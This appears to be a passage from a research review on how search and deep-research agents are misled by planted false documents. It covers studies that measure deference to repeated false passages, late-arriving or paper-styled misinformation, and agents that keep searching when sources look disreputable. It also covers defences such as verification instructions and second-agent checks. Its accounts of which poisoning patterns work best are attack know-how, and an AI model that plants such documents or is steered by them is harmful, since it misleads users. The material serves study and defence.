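The test behind these figures is hard in ways that many real questions aren't. Its records are invented, so a model can't tell from memory that the false answer is wrong, as it often could with HotpotQA. The false answer is also stated directly, while the agent has to work out the true one, and this difference accounts for much of the effect. When one true report stated the answer directly, accuracy rose to 63%. Even then, the agent gave the false summary's answer on 29 of the 81 tasks, although the rest of the chain of records supported the true report.

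HotpotQA has a milder form of the same imbalance, because a planted passage can answer the whole question while the true evidence is split between two gold passages. The large gains from specific guidance also don't reliably predict how well it would protect against real attacks, since whoever wrote the guidance knew that the false document would be a summary. An attacker who forged a delivery record instead would get past an instruction to trust records over summaries.

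### Copies of one false answer

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, November 2026) measures conditional deference on 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, using a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Yang, Zeng and Li left the passage containing the correct answer in place and added one, three or eight short passages that gave the same false answer in different words. The agents were Qwen2.5 in three sizes and Search-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to search.

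One false passage caused agents to miss 29% to 48% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, and eight caused them to miss 58% to 66%. The 32-billion-parameter model was misled about as often as the 7-billion-parameter model. These rates cover only the 17% to 26% of questions that the agents had answered correctly from the clean corpus.

Yang, Zeng and Li also added copies of the true answer, written in the same way, so early stopping can be measured separately from being misled. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question in the clean corpus, 1.91 with eight false copies and 1.89 with eight true ones. The added copies made it stop sooner whether their answer was right or wrong.

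The copies also made the models less likely to retrieve the gold passage. Among questions answered correctly from the clean corpus, three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model retrieved that passage 53% to 72% of the time with one false copy, but only 20% to 31% with eight. With eight copies, they gave the false answer 25% to 34% of the time when they retrieved the gold passage and 70% to 85% when they did not. Some of that difference may be because the questions were easier, since a passage that is easy to find may also be easy to understand. But the pattern matches GPT-5.4's on *DRNoise*, where most of the harm came from the agent's failure to collect evidence.

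More searching is not enough by itself. Search-R1 still deferred on 55.5% of questions with eight copies when it was forced to search at least three times. Yang, Zeng and Li instead trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of searches that continued past the copies to the linking article, then used rewards that penalised a wrong answer more than a refusal. With eight copies, conditional deference fell from 58.8% to 28.9% and accuracy rose from 5.5% to 16.7%. The trained agent still missed most answers. It also declined 27.8% of questions even when the evidence was intact, so part of the drop in deference may come from refusing to answer.

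### When every search result is false

On HotpotQA, an agent may also reject a false document because it can already answer the question without searching. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) measured this in *DeepStress* by replacing the search tool with a language model that wrote one document for each query, so they could control how many documents were false. They tested 12 systems on 200 questions each from HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus.

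When every document was false, the systems still answered 33.75% of the HotpotQA questions correctly on average, compared with 0.33% on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort scored 60% on HotpotQA in this condition, only slightly below the 65.5% it scored without a search tool. The 60% therefore reflects memory more than skill at weighing sources, so Rousseau and colleagues also want HotpotQA results to include a score without search.

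The false documents in this test did not all support the same wrong answer, so they were easier to distrust than a set planted to support one. When half of the documents were false, an agent could in principle search several times and keep the answer that recurred. Accuracy across both datasets still fell from 81.0% to 68.2% for GPT-5 mini at medium effort, and from 80.2% to 51.0% for Search-R1.

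An agent can also be too suspicious of its sources. In another condition, the content was true but appeared to come from disreputable websites. Search-R1 scored about the same as before. GPT-5 mini at high effort fell from 63.2% correct to 33.0%, mainly because it more often kept searching until it reached its limit of 100 searches. It reached the limit in 62.7% of runs, compared with 32.0% when the sources looked reliable. Instructions or training that make an agent check more could therefore lower its accuracy if it never finds a source it accepts.

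### When the false document arrives

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* found that false documents misled agents that write long reports most often when the documents arrived late, even though early results steer later searches. Each of its 100 tasks had a false conclusion and documents written to support it. The agents adopted that conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they appeared in later searches and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote the report.

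When an agent finds a false claim later in its research, less research remains that could contradict or displace it. KidnapRAG's documents avoid that risk by diverting the research itself, whereas these documents only made a claim. The position of these documents in the search results hardly mattered, but agents adopted the conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like research papers and in 37.5% when they looked like social media posts.

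The study also separates finding a false document from believing it. For the model Intern-S1-Pro in the WebThinker framework, the calculation is

72.0% retrieved × 76.4% adopted once retrieved = 55.0% of reports.

In a second framework, DeerFlow, the same model retrieved the documents for 94.0% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 80.9% of those, or 76.0% of all tasks. Most of the difference between the frameworks therefore came from how often the agent found the documents rather than how it judged them.

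Some of the false conclusions concerned things that don't exist, such as an invented feature of a chemistry program. An agent may then find no source that either supports or contradicts the claim. When asked in a separate check with search access, five models, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro, each classified every document in the collection as misleading. Yet as a research agent, DeepSeek-V4 Pro adopted the false conclusions in 60% of its reports in one framework and 65% in the other.

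True documents can mislead an agent too. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added documents that correctly answered a similar question to the user's. For example, the user might want the official Best Picture winner, while the document names the film first announced as the winner. This resembles the "home games" condition in the false-chain test. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average, and by at most 17.3, across 12 combinations of agent and benchmark, none on HotpotQA.

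Much of the difference between agents came from which documents they opened. On one benchmark, the added documents appeared in search results in all 100 runs for both Tongyi DeepResearch and Gemini 3 Flash. Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs and lost 17.3 points, while Gemini did so in 2 runs and lost 3.3 points. On BrowseComp-Plus, the extra facts seemed to help Gemini, whose accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%.

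### Telling the agent to check

All four studies that measured how often agents adopt a wrong answer from added documents also tried instructing the agents to be more careful, without telling them what form the misleading text would take.

| Study and agent | What the figure measures | Normal instructions | Told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 | Conditional deference | 84.0% | 69.1% |
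| *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, three models in DeerFlow | Reports that adopt the false conclusion | 60–76% | 37–57% |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | Answers taken from the neighbouring question | 20.7% | 14.3% |
| Yang, Zeng and Li, Qwen2.5-7B with eight false copies | Conditional deference | 58.8% | 61.0% |

The instructions helped the larger models somewhat but left most of the problem unsolved, and they did not help the smallest model. An agent given only a general request to verify must decide what counts as verification, and it may treat the one document it found stating an answer as confirmation of that answer. The specific *DRNoise* guidance worked much better because it defined verification as comparing any stated answer with the underlying records.

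Another approach, tested in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, is to have a second agent search for evidence on each important claim in the finished report and correct the text. This lowered adoption to between 20% and 58%, depending on the model. Combining it with the instruction to verify gave 15% to 62%, and for the model at 62%, the combination was slightly worse than either measure alone. The second agent searched the same corpus as the first, so it could find the false documents again and accept them.

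*FALCA* (2026) gives a second agent the narrower task of looking for evidence against the proposed answer before looking for evidence in its favour. For the supplier question, the agent would search for a late delivery by Orison Fabrication. This check targets the failure that *DRNoise* found most often, since it makes the agent keep searching after it has seen an answer. It still works only if true evidence is available and the agent judges it correctly.

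None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. Recent models have become much better at rejecting false chains when given all the text, and GPT-5.4 fits that trend, with 91 correct answers when every record was supplied. It solved only 12 of those tasks when it had to find the records itself, so better reading alone may not make newer agents search long enough.
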